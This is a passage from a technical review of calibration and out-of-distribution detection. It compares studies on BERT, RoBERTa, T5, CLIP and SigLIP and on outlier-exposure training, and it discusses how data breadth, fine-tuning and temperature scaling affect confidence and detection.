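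Desai and Durrett also fine-tuned RoBERTa with a weight decay of 0.1 and a lower learning rate than BERT, which had no weight decay. Guo and colleagues found that calibration changed with weight decay, so these settings could account for some of the small differences.

On HellaSWAG, changing the training labels affected calibration much more than changing the network. With label smoothing, a classifier learns to assign 90% probability to the correct answer and spread the rest over the others. This cut RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14 points but raised it on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81. Label smoothing apparently lowers confidence everywhere, which helps only where the classifier was very overconfident.

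The best temperatures also differed between familiar and unfamiliar text, as in Li and Hoiem's experiments with images. For BERT, the best value was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG. (A temperature of 0.99 hardly changes any confidence, so it can't explain the reported drop on SWAG from 2.49 to 0.85 points.)

Desai and Durrett also tested two older and much smaller networks, DA and ESIM, which start from pre-trained vectors for single words. On SNLI, their calibration errors were 1.02 and 1.33 points, lower than those of BERT and RoBERTa before temperature scaling. On MNLI, their errors were 8.79 and 12.78 points, higher than those of both newer models, so the older networks' good calibration on familiar text didn't carry over to other genres. They also differ from BERT in size and architecture, so pre-training on whole passages is only one possible reason for BERT's lower error on MNLI.

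### Film review classifiers tested on other texts

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to label short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They then measured how well MSP detected five kinds of outlier: newsgroup posts, photo captions, English sentences from a translation dataset, and sentence pairs from two inference datasets.

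The table shows averages over the five sets. The false-alarm rate is FPR95, here the share of film reviews wrongly flagged. Word2vec and GloVe are collections of pre-trained word vectors. LSTMs and convolutional networks are older types of neural network.

| Classifier | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 85.4% | 60.4% |
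| Convolutional network with GloVe | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| BERT Base | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT Large | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa Large | 43.0% | 88.7% |

All three transformers did much better than the older models. On newsgroup posts, the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 17%, which means it was usually more confident about the posts than about film reviews. This may be because long posts contain more words that the classifier counts as positive or negative, and their effects can add up to an extreme score.

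But RoBERTa, with its broader pre-training, was not clearly better than BERT. Its average AUROC was 0.3 points higher than BERT Large's, but its false-alarm rate was also 12.5 points higher. Most of the false-alarm gap comes from two test sets. On one of them, photo captions, the false-alarm rate was 61% for RoBERTa and 23% for BERT Large, although their AUROCs were close (89% and 91%). A few captions that receive very high confidence can cause this, because the confidence threshold has to rise until it catches 95% of the captions, and a higher threshold also flags more familiar inputs.

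Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that more diverse pre-training data can improve robustness, but their evidence concerns accuracy on text that differs from the training data, and their results on detecting unfamiliar inputs don't support the same conclusion. When models trained on SST-2 were tested on longer film reviews from IMDb, for example, BERT Large's accuracy fell by 5.3 points and RoBERTa's by 2.8. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison reflects a larger pre-training corpus as well as a more diverse one.

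They also point out that the amount of pre-training text can't fully explain the transformers' lead. GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on roughly 3 billion, yet classifiers using GloVe detected outliers far less well. What a network learns from its text evidently matters too. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, whereas BERT's features for a word depend on the words around it.

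### Longer fine-tuning and overconfidence

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, dispute the idea that pre-training makes classifiers better calibrated. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, another pre-trained transformer, on four tasks. In separate experiments, they varied the number of labelled examples, from none to 1,024 per class (8,192 for MNLI), and the number of training steps. They also replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones. None of these experiments compared pre-training on narrow text with pre-training on broad text.

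Calibration went through two phases. At first, accuracy and confidence both rose, and calibration error went up or down depending on which rose faster. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising, so calibration error grew. Pre-training helps a classifier fit its training data, and Chen and colleagues argue that its effect on calibration depends on the phase. It can lower calibration error if accuracy still has room to improve, but it mainly adds confidence once accuracy has levelled off. They think earlier studies found a benefit because those studies used tasks on which accuracy could still rise.

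This is another reason to be careful with the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa. A network that learns a task faster may reach the second phase sooner, so the result can depend on when fine-tuning stops. Desai and Durrett trained for at most three passes through the data and stopped early if results on the development data got worse. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison of calibration methods, RoBERTa averaged 96.2% confidence on MNLI but was 85.9% accurate. That 10-point gap is far larger than any difference between BERT and RoBERTa on familiar text, although the datasets and training methods differed.

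Chen and colleagues also found that confidence in wrong answers rose throughout training, and that pre-training and larger models raised it further. They treat this as evidence of poor calibration, but it isn't sufficient, because confidence in wrong answers can rise simply because a classifier becomes more accurate. For example, a classifier that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 95% and is right 95% of the time, but the second has higher confidence in its wrong answers. Unlike calibration error, however, this measure does show whether confidence could warn a user about individual mistakes.

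Separating the effects of a larger corpus and longer pre-training requires changing one at a time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* did this for image classifiers by pre-training the same networks on subsets of two large image collections, then fine-tuning them on ImageNet. Subset size had little consistent effect on calibration error, while longer pre-training slightly raised calibration error and improved accuracy. If text networks behave the same way, RoBERTa's extra data and training would probably not improve its calibration much on familiar text.

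### New topics and new styles

The outliers for the film review classifiers differed from the training text in both subject and style. Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish semantic shift from background shift in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, as when a news classifier receives an article on a topic outside its list. A background shift is a covariate shift in style or source, as when a classifier trained on film reviews receives restaurant reviews.

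They argue that MSP can't be expected to notice a background shift. Suppose a text $x$ consists of semantic features $s$ and background features $b$, which are independent of each other, and $b$ is also independent of the label $y$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(b \mid y)\,p(s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The factor $p(b \mid y)$ cancels because it is the same for every label. An ideal classifier is therefore equally confident whatever the style. Real classifiers only approximate this, and in real text the style often gives some information about the label.

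The alternative score they test is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict for a language model trained on the known texts. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

If the language model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A high perplexity suggests that the text is an outlier. Unlike maximum softmax probability (MSP), perplexity depends on everything in the text, including its style.

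Arora and colleagues computed MSP with RoBERTa and perplexity with GPT-2, a language model of similar size. The table shows AUROC for some of their tests.

| Known texts | Test texts | Change | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 news topics | 36 other news topics | Topic | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| 4 kinds of Wikipedia subject | 10 other kinds | Topic | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDb) | Style | 66.2% | 97.9% |
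| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Style | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| Inference pairs (SNLI) | Inference pairs (MNLI) | Style | 75.6% | 96.7% |

MSP was better at detecting new topics and perplexity was better at detecting new styles, but only the new topics are true outliers. The film review classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews it was trained for. Rejecting the Yelp reviews would be a mistake, so MSP's low AUROC on them is appropriate.

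Perplexity also has a weakness with repetitive text. Its AUROC was 19.6%, far below chance, on MNLI sentences with "and true is true" added five times. Language models predict repeated phrases easily, so these strange sentences looked more familiar than ordinary ones.

In another experiment, they started with the 40 most common news topics as known classes and moved ten topics at a time to the outliers. MSP detected outliers better as fewer topics remained known. This agrees with Huang and Li's results for ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker because the outliers changed along with the known classes.

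### Detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested whether RoBERTa detects outliers better before fine-tuning. They used the network without fine-tuning to compute features for the known texts, then scored new texts by their Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance from these features. The table shows the FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance, which here is the share of test texts accepted as known. The fine-tuned network was trained in the ordinary way on the known classes.

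| Known texts | Test texts | Fine-tuned | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | Inference pairs (RTE) | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | News articles | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 61.8% | 0.4% |
| Some news topics | Other news topics | 46.7% | 93.9% |

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained network separated texts from different sources almost perfectly, but on new topics from the same source its false-positive rate was close to the 95% expected from guessing. Nearest-neighbour distance did somewhat better, with a rate of 84.5%. Yang and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with DINOv2 on images.

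Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the features are arranged. Before fine-tuning, all newsgroup posts lie close together whatever their topic, and texts from other sources lie elsewhere. One pass of fine-tuning increased the average angle between the means of two topics from 1.5 to 91 degrees. The topics then form separate clusters, and texts from other sources can land between them, where their distance to the nearest cluster is less unusual. The same separation helps detect new topics, because the network now has features that distinguish one topic from another.

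Longer fine-tuning made Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting outliers and MSP better. With newsgroup posts as known texts and RTE as outliers, going from one to ten passes lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 96.1% to 94.5% and raised that of MSP from 75.7% to 83.3%. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.8%. Stopping early preserves some of the distance score's performance but leaves accuracy and MSP's AUROC lower. A developer could avoid this trade-off by keeping a copy of the network that hasn't been fine-tuned and using it as a filter, as Yang and colleagues did with images.

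Such a filter would also reject texts that the classifier can handle. In the fourth row of the table, the known texts are long film reviews and the test texts are short ones with the same two labels. The untouched network flagged nearly all the short reviews, but a classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on the long ones labelled 89.2% of them correctly.

Uppaal and colleagues say they chose RoBERTa because earlier studies had shown that its diverse pre-training data makes it better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. But in one of the studies they cite, a 2020 comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, RoBERTa had no clear advantage over BERT Large. Uppaal and colleagues didn't test BERT, so their results don't show whether the more diverse data matters.

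Fine-tuning may also remove information useful for calibration. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that RoBERTa is well calibrated at predicting hidden words before fine-tuning, and argues that full fine-tuning discards features that support this calibration.

### Training on one genre or several

MNLI contains ten genres of written and spoken English, so it would suit a controlled test of diversity. Researchers could train one classifier on telephone conversations and another on the same number of examples from several genres, then compare their calibration and how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, using genres neither was trained on. None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison.

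Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers only on telephone conversations and tested them on telephone conversations, letters and face-to-face conversations. BERT Base was right on 81.4% of the telephone examples, 82.3% of the letters and 80.8% of the face-to-face examples, and RoBERTa's accuracy was just as stable. The narrow training set did little harm to accuracy, so a broader one would have little lost accuracy to recover. The researchers didn't train a classifier on all genres or report calibration for these tests.

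SNLI, whose sentences come mostly from photo captions, and the more varied MNLI allow a rougher comparison. Arora and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on each and tested both on RTE, an inference dataset based on news and Wikipedia. Accuracy was 67.5% after training on SNLI and 76.5% after training on MNLI. SNLI has about 549,000 training examples and MNLI about 393,000, so size can't explain the difference.

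RTE was also harder to distinguish from MNLI, the more varied dataset, than from SNLI. The AUROC of perplexity was 94.6% with SNLI as the known text and 68.0% with MNLI. For MSP the difference was small, 78.7% versus 76.5%. The lower figures are acceptable because RTE's examples are inference problems that the classifier should answer, and broader training made it better at answering them. But the two datasets also differ in how their makers collected and labelled the examples, and the study doesn't report calibration error or test both classifiers on the same true outliers.

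The question is also open for language models that generate text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how uncertain these models are with how well they predict real text, and finds that the mismatch shrinks very slowly as models grow. The training details of three of the four model families it studies aren't public, and the paper calls for experiments with controlled data mixtures to separate the effects of model size, dataset size and dataset composition.

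## CLIP models trained on different web collections

Several groups have trained the same CLIP network designs on different collections of captioned images from the web. This makes comparisons between CLIP models more useful than the comparison of BERT with RoBERTa, which differ in too many ways to show what broader text contributes. OpenAI trained the original CLIP models on WIT, an unpublished collection of 400 million image and caption pairs. The non-profit LAION then built open collections of up to 5 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

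### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The similarity between an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

In each training step, CLIP receives $N$ images and their $N$ captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. A softmax turns each image's similarities into probabilities for the captions, and another does the same for each caption over the images. Training raises the probabilities of the true pairs by minimising the following loss, given in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025):

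$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\ell_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\ell_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_{ji}}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, multiplied by a number that CLIP also learns in training.

In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies images without being trained on the task. A developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares each new image with these texts. A softmax over the similarities gives the class probabilities.

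The learned multiplier has a large effect on confidence. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22 to three class names. A multiplier of 100, roughly the value in OpenAI's models, gives 99% confidence in the first class, while a multiplier of 30 gives 76%. Training sets the multiplier to the value that works best for matching images to captions, which may not give the right confidence for a particular list of classes.

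Zero-shot classification also removes one confounder. Differences in fine-tuning complicated the earlier comparisons of pre-trained networks, but these models have no fine-tuning at all.

### Calibration with WIT, LAION and other collections

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The CLIP models' training collections ranged from 3 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. They included WIT, three sizes of LAION (80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs) and parts of CommonPool, which, like LAION, comes from Common Crawl.

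They measured calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on six shifted sets, including sketches and artworks. For detection, the known images came from ImageNet and the outliers from six collections, including ImageNet-O and NINCO. They scored outliers for zero-shot models with maximum concept matching (MCM), which is MSP computed with a much higher temperature.

CLIP models trained on WIT and those trained on LAION formed separate groups when Tu and colleagues plotted calibration against accuracy. Models trained on different LAION subsets could have similar accuracy but different calibration, and those trained on LAION-80M were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had found CLIP to be well calibrated, which Tu and colleagues attribute mainly to that study's use of models trained on WIT.

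The table shows their results for one design, a large vision transformer. Accuracy and calibration error are averages over the ImageNet sets, and AUROC is an average over the outlier sets. The last column gives calibration error before and after temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs. (The WIT row comes from a separate comparison in the paper, which seems to use the same tests.)

| Training collection | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
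|---|---|---|---|
| WIT | 72% | 88% | 6 → 5 |
| LAION-400M | 68% | 86% | 17 → 6 |
| LAION-2B | 72% | 88% | 11 → 4 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 89% | 9 → 6 |
| CommonPool | 72% | 87% | 3 → 4 |
| CommonPool, filtered | 75% | 88% | 8 → 3 |
| DFN-2B | 78% | 91% | 7 → 4 |

The models trained on WIT, LAION-2B and unfiltered CommonPool had the same accuracy and almost the same AUROC, but their calibration errors were 6, 11 and 3 points. After temperature scaling, the errors were 4 or 5 points. The choice of collection therefore strongly affected the models' raw confidence, but temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, removed most of the difference.

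Dataset size can't explain the gap between WIT and LAION-400M, since both contain about 400 million image-text pairs. A smaller transformer had a calibration error of 5 points when trained on WIT and 13 points when trained on LAION-400M. After temperature scaling, the errors were 6 and 5 points, respectively.

A second study, *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), supports this reading. It tested 35 models that link images and text. Temperature scaling brought their average calibration error down to about 5 points, compared with 15 for models trained on ImageNet. Fitting the temperature took only 40 to 50 images, even for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has different classes, also lowered the error on ImageNet artworks.

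In the experiments on missing subtypes, a temperature fitted on familiar images was too low for unfamiliar ones. But for CLIP, a temperature fitted on photographs also improved calibration on the shifted sets. This may be because web collections contain many sketches and artworks, so these styles are more familiar to CLIP than to a network trained on ImageNet photographs. If so, broad training data makes one correction work for more kinds of image, though it doesn't guarantee the right level of confidence.

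The results for fine-tuned models fit this explanation. Tu and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, although both had learned from web collections. But fine-tuning also changed the training task from matching images with captions to ordinary classification, so the narrower data may not have caused the worse calibration.

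### Size, filtering or variety

LAION-2B has five times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M. Training the large transformer on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M lowered its calibration error by 6 points before temperature scaling and 2 points after, and raised its AUROC by 2 points. In the smaller transformer, calibration didn't change and AUROC rose by 1 point. A larger crawl usually also contains more kinds of object, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

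Some accuracy results suggest that larger collections help partly because they include rarer objects. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) lists results for SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, trained on either 30 million or 10 billion pairs. With the larger collection, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10's ten common classes and from 22.0% to 90.8% on a test of identifying car models. The paper attributes such gaps partly to the broader range of concepts in larger collections. It gives no results for calibration or detection.

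The CommonPool rows show the effect of filtering. The filter used an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption matched its image, then removed poor matches. Filtering raised AUROC from 87% to 88% in the pair of models that used the large transformer, and from 73% to 77% in the pair that used the smaller one. Removing image-caption pairs can't add new kinds of image, so a wider range of content doesn't explain these gains. Before temperature scaling, filtering increased the calibration error by 5 points in both designs. After scaling, the filtered and unfiltered models were about equally well calibrated.

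Comparing MetaCLIP-400M with LAION-400M comes closer to testing the effect of variety. The two collections have the same number of pairs. MetaCLIP's makers used a list of concepts to balance theirs, so that common subjects would not leave too little room for rare ones. With the large transformer, AUROC was 3 points higher for MetaCLIP-400M, and calibration error after temperature scaling was 6 points for both. With the smaller transformer, AUROC was only 1 point higher for MetaCLIP-400M, and calibration error after scaling was worse, at 8 points compared with 5 for LAION-400M.

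The two collections differ in filtering as well as balancing. LAION's makers removed image-text pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model scored below 0.3 for similarity, although Tu and colleagues list LAION as unfiltered. MetaCLIP was also 6 to 8 points more accurate, which could account for its better detection. Tu and colleagues found that among CLIP models trained on the same source, more accurate models tended to be better detectors.

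The relationship between ImageNet accuracy and outlier detection differed between data sources. At the same ImageNet accuracy, models trained on WIT detected outliers better than models trained on LAION in three of the tests. Tu and colleagues conclude that the source affects detection more than the number of image-text pairs does. But the differences are small enough for other choices to matter. For one WIT-trained model, changing only the class descriptions moved the average AUROC between 83% and 86%.

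### Fine-tuning on 12,000 classes

The fine-tuned models provide the clearest case of detection improving without calibration improving. After web pre-training, some were fine-tuned directly on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes. Others were first fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K, a selection of about 12,000 classes from the full ImageNet collection. Both groups classify images into the same 1,000 classes, and Tu and colleagues used MSP to detect outliers with both.

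The models with the extra stage generally detected outliers better in every test, although they were not noticeably more accurate. Tu and colleagues saw no corresponding improvement in calibration.

They suggest that the broader range of classes helps a model keep more of its general ability during fine-tuning. Learning to tell 12,000 classes apart may also have given the network finer features. The final stage of training, which was the same kind for both groups, may then set the level of confidence. This would explain why only detection improved, but the study didn't test this explanation.

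The extra stage adds images and training time as well as classes, so the gain may not come from variety alone. Overlap between the added classes and the test outliers could also contribute, but detection also improved on NINCO, where most classes don't overlap.

The study's two versions give opposite accounts of how fine-tuning generally affects calibration. The earlier one, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), states that fine-tuned models tend to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error, while the later one states that their calibration error is higher. Both describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, which fits only the later wording. Both versions report that the ImageNet-12K stage helped detection and didn't change the pattern in calibration.

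Detection and calibration can also vary separately when the training data stays the same. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared thousands of small image networks that differed only in design. Across networks of widely varying accuracy, calibration error had no apparent correlation with AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, including house numbers.

### Six web sources and their mixtures

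Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, controlled the training data more closely. They trained CLIP models with the same 50-layer image network on six sources:

- 15 million pairs from the photo site Flickr
- 15 million from LAION
- 12 million from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with their alternative text
- 12 million from the discussion site Reddit
- 15 million from the stock-photo company Shutterstock
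- 5 million from Wikipedia, in a collection also called WIT but unrelated to OpenAI's

They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on four shifted versions of it, but not confidence or outlier detection. Their main measure was effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted set exceeds the level predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. With it, they could compare models trained on different amounts of data.

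No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and Reddit did best on objects in unusual positions and settings. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did best on artworks. All six sources gave the same trend on a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet.

Nguyen and colleagues then combined 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, making the mixture the same size as each source alone. Training on the mixture gave robustness between the levels for the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same trend, and changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

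They derive the same pattern for a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the directions that separate the classes in two collections, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples taken from each. The classifier trained on the mixture points, on average, in the direction

$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{n_1\theta_1 + n_2\theta_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The linear classifier's robustness depends on the angles between its direction, $\bar{\theta}$, and the directions that separate the classes in the test sets. Because $\bar{\theta}$ lies between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the classifier's robustness lies between that of classifiers using $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Unlike a linear classifier, which has only one direction, a deep network could in principle use different features for different styles, but this apparently didn't help much in these experiments.

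Nguyen and colleagues conclude that sampling at random from every available source doesn't produce a better dataset. Their conclusion holds for a developer who knows which shift to expect and can pick the best source for it, but one who doesn't know may still prefer the mixture because it avoids the worst result.

A controlled test of whether variety improves calibration and detection could use the same design. It would fix the network, the training objective, the number of image-caption pairs, the number of passes through them and the quality of the captions, and vary only the number of sources or concepts. Researchers would measure calibration before and after temperature scaling, and compare detection between models of equal accuracy on the same outliers. The Flickr and LAION mixtures already meet most of these conditions, but Nguyen and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the models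 trained on them.

### Newer models

Newer models are harder to compare because their makers usually change the data and the training method together. According to *LR0.FM* (2025), SigLIP uses its own collection of 10 billion image-caption pairs. It also uses a different training objective, which classifies each pair as a match or not, independently of the other captions.

In tests by Tu and colleagues, a large SigLIP model detected unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 91% and had a calibration error of 7 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 4. ViTamin, another recent design, was more accurate (79% compared with 75%) and had an AUROC of 89%, but its calibration error was 21 points and temperature scaling reduced it only to 17. High accuracy and fairly good detection therefore don't ensure good calibration, even after temperature scaling.

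*Language as a Label* (2025) reports that SigLIP was worse calibrated than two CLIP-style models at recognising everyday postures. It attributes this to SigLIP's training objective rather than its data. The models in that test used the same temperature, which may explain why Tu and colleagues got a better result for SigLIP.

For detection, the choice of score can change the comparison between models. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, show that with $K$ classes, similarities $\ell_c$ and a high temperature $T$,

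$$\text{MCM} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\left(\max_c \ell_c - \text{mean}_c\, \ell_c\right)$$

The score measures how much the best match exceeds the average match. Like MSP, it doesn't depend on how strong the matches are overall, so an image that matches every class poorly can still look familiar. With 200 bird species as the known classes, MCM had an FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted as known) of 23%, compared with 2% for the highest similarity alone.

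De la Jara and colleagues compared five scores on CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, a recent model from Meta. The best score depended on the model in 7 of 13 tests. Tu and colleagues used only one score, MCM, for their zero-shot models, so another score might change their comparison of WIT and LAION.

The newer models' gains were also uneven. For satellite images, the best score's FPR95 was 64.5% with CLIP, 54.0% with SigLIP 2 and 35.0% with Perception Encoder. When the known images covered several visual styles, the FPR95 was above 80% with all three. These models differ in training data, method and, in SigLIP 2's case, image resolution, so the results don't show which change helped.

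*COOkeD* (2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP is very poor at detecting near outliers in domains unfamiliar to it. When the known classes were textures, an 18-layer network trained on texture images did significantly better.

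## Classifiers trained to be unsure on varied outliers

CLIP learned varied features from broad web collections, but it wasn't trained to identify the images that a later task would count as outliers. A developer can train for this directly by giving a classifier example outliers and penalising confident predictions on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) call this method outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*.

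The example outliers need no labels, so a developer can take them from almost any large collection that leaves out the known classes. In use, the classifier will also receive other kinds of outliers. Outlier exposure is useful only if the classifier becomes unsure about those too, which seems more likely if the examples are varied.

### The outlier exposure loss

The method adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

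$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\,\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

The second term is smallest when the classifier gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability, $1/K$, on an example outlier. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1 for text so that accuracy would hardly change.

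Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an outlier logits of 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the penalty is 2.14. The lowest possible penalty is 1.10, which occurs when the three logits are equal. The derivative of the penalty with respect to each logit is $p_k - 1/3$, or 0.53, −0.22 and −0.32. A training step therefore lowers the first logit and raises the other two. After enough steps the confidence is close to 0.33, and MSP marks the input as an outlier.

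### Results on images and text

Hendrycks and colleagues first trained each classifier in the ordinary way, then briefly continued training a copy with the penalty. They took the example outliers from three collections:

- 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, without those that also appear in the CIFAR sets
- ImageNet-22K, without the standard 1,000 classes
- sentences from Wikipedia articles

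The test outliers came from other datasets. The table shows MSP's average results without and then with outlier exposure. False alarms are the share of known inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers, or 90% in the three text tasks.

| Known inputs | Example outliers | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Web pictures | 98.0% → 100.0% | 6.3% → 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Web pictures | 89.3% → 97.8% | 34.9% → 9.5% |
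| CIFAR-100 | Web pictures | 73.1% → 87.9% | 62.7% → 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% → 92.2% | 66.3% → 14.0% |
| Places365 scenes | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% → 90.6% | 63.5% → 28.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7% → 97.7% | 42.4% → 4.9% |
| Short questions | Wikipedia sentences | 82.1% → 99.3% | 43.5% → 0.8% |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% → 89.3% | 74.9% → 27.3% |

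The gains from outlier exposure depend much less on artificial noise than those from ImageNet pre-training did. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC on the five sets of photographs from 73.1% to 83.5%. In the 2019 pre-training study, which used the same type of network and the same five sets, pre-training raised the average by 2.4 points.

The text classifiers were small networks of an older type that had not been pre-trained on whole passages. BERT Base later reached 88.1% on film reviews without training on any example outliers, though the test texts were different. Broad pre-training is therefore another way to prepare a classifier for unfamiliar inputs.

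Detection can improve even when the test outliers don't look like the training outliers. The house-number classifier was trained to be unsure on web photographs of ordinary things, and it got better at flagging emojis and photographed letters, with AUROCs of 99.8% and 100%. It scored above 96% on both without this training, so the gains could only be small.

Outliers close to the known classes were a harder test, and the results were mixed. The CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 pictures rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and the Places365 classifier's AUROC for detecting scenes from 69 other categories rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. But the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC for detecting other ImageNet classes rose from 72.8% to 97.9%.

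How closely the example outliers resemble the test outliers could explain the last two results. The Tiny ImageNet classifier's example outliers came from the same large collection as its test outliers, while the Places365 classifier's were mostly objects and it had to reject scenes. Roady and colleagues saw the same contrast when they used scenes as example outliers for an ImageNet network. The CIFAR-100 result fits this explanation less well, because the web pictures are varied and look much like the CIFAR sets.

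The choice of score also affects detection after this kind of training. MSP uses only the highest class probability, but the penalty acts on all the class probabilities. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the penalty as the score instead, the average AUROC for Tiny ImageNet rose from 92.2% to 95.5%.

### Calibration when half the inputs are outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested calibration on an equal mixture of known images and outliers. They counted every answer on an outlier as wrong, since none of the classes is correct. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on known images can do very badly on such a test.

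Suppose a ten-class classifier gives 100 known images a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right. It also gives 100 outliers a confidence of 0.9, and all of those answers count as wrong. All 200 answers fall into one bin with an accuracy of 45%, so the calibration error is 45 points. If the classifier instead gives the outliers a confidence of 0.1, they fall into a separate bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points. The known images have no gap, so the calibration error averages 5 points.

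In the experiment, outlier exposure lowered the average calibration error from 12.6 to 5.6 points for CIFAR-10, from 11.3 to 6.5 for CIFAR-100 and from 9.0 to 4.8 for Tiny ImageNet. The researchers had applied temperature scaling both with and without outlier exposure, fitting the temperature on known images.

The improvement comes at least partly from better detection, as in the example. It isn't evidence that confidence on known images became more accurate. The figures would also change if outliers made up a tenth of the test instead of half. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable with ten classes, because the highest probability can't fall below 0.1. Hendrycks and colleagues rescaled confidence so that 0.1 became 0, which lowered the CIFAR-10 error further, from 5.6 to 4.1 points.

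### Narrow examples and small numbers of examples

The choice of example outliers matters a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to the known images, the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise but did not get better at detecting other outliers.

Artificial images from a generative network helped slightly more. An earlier method trains the network to make images close to the boundary between the classifier's known classes. On CIFAR-10, this method raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training the same classifier on real web pictures raised it to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%.

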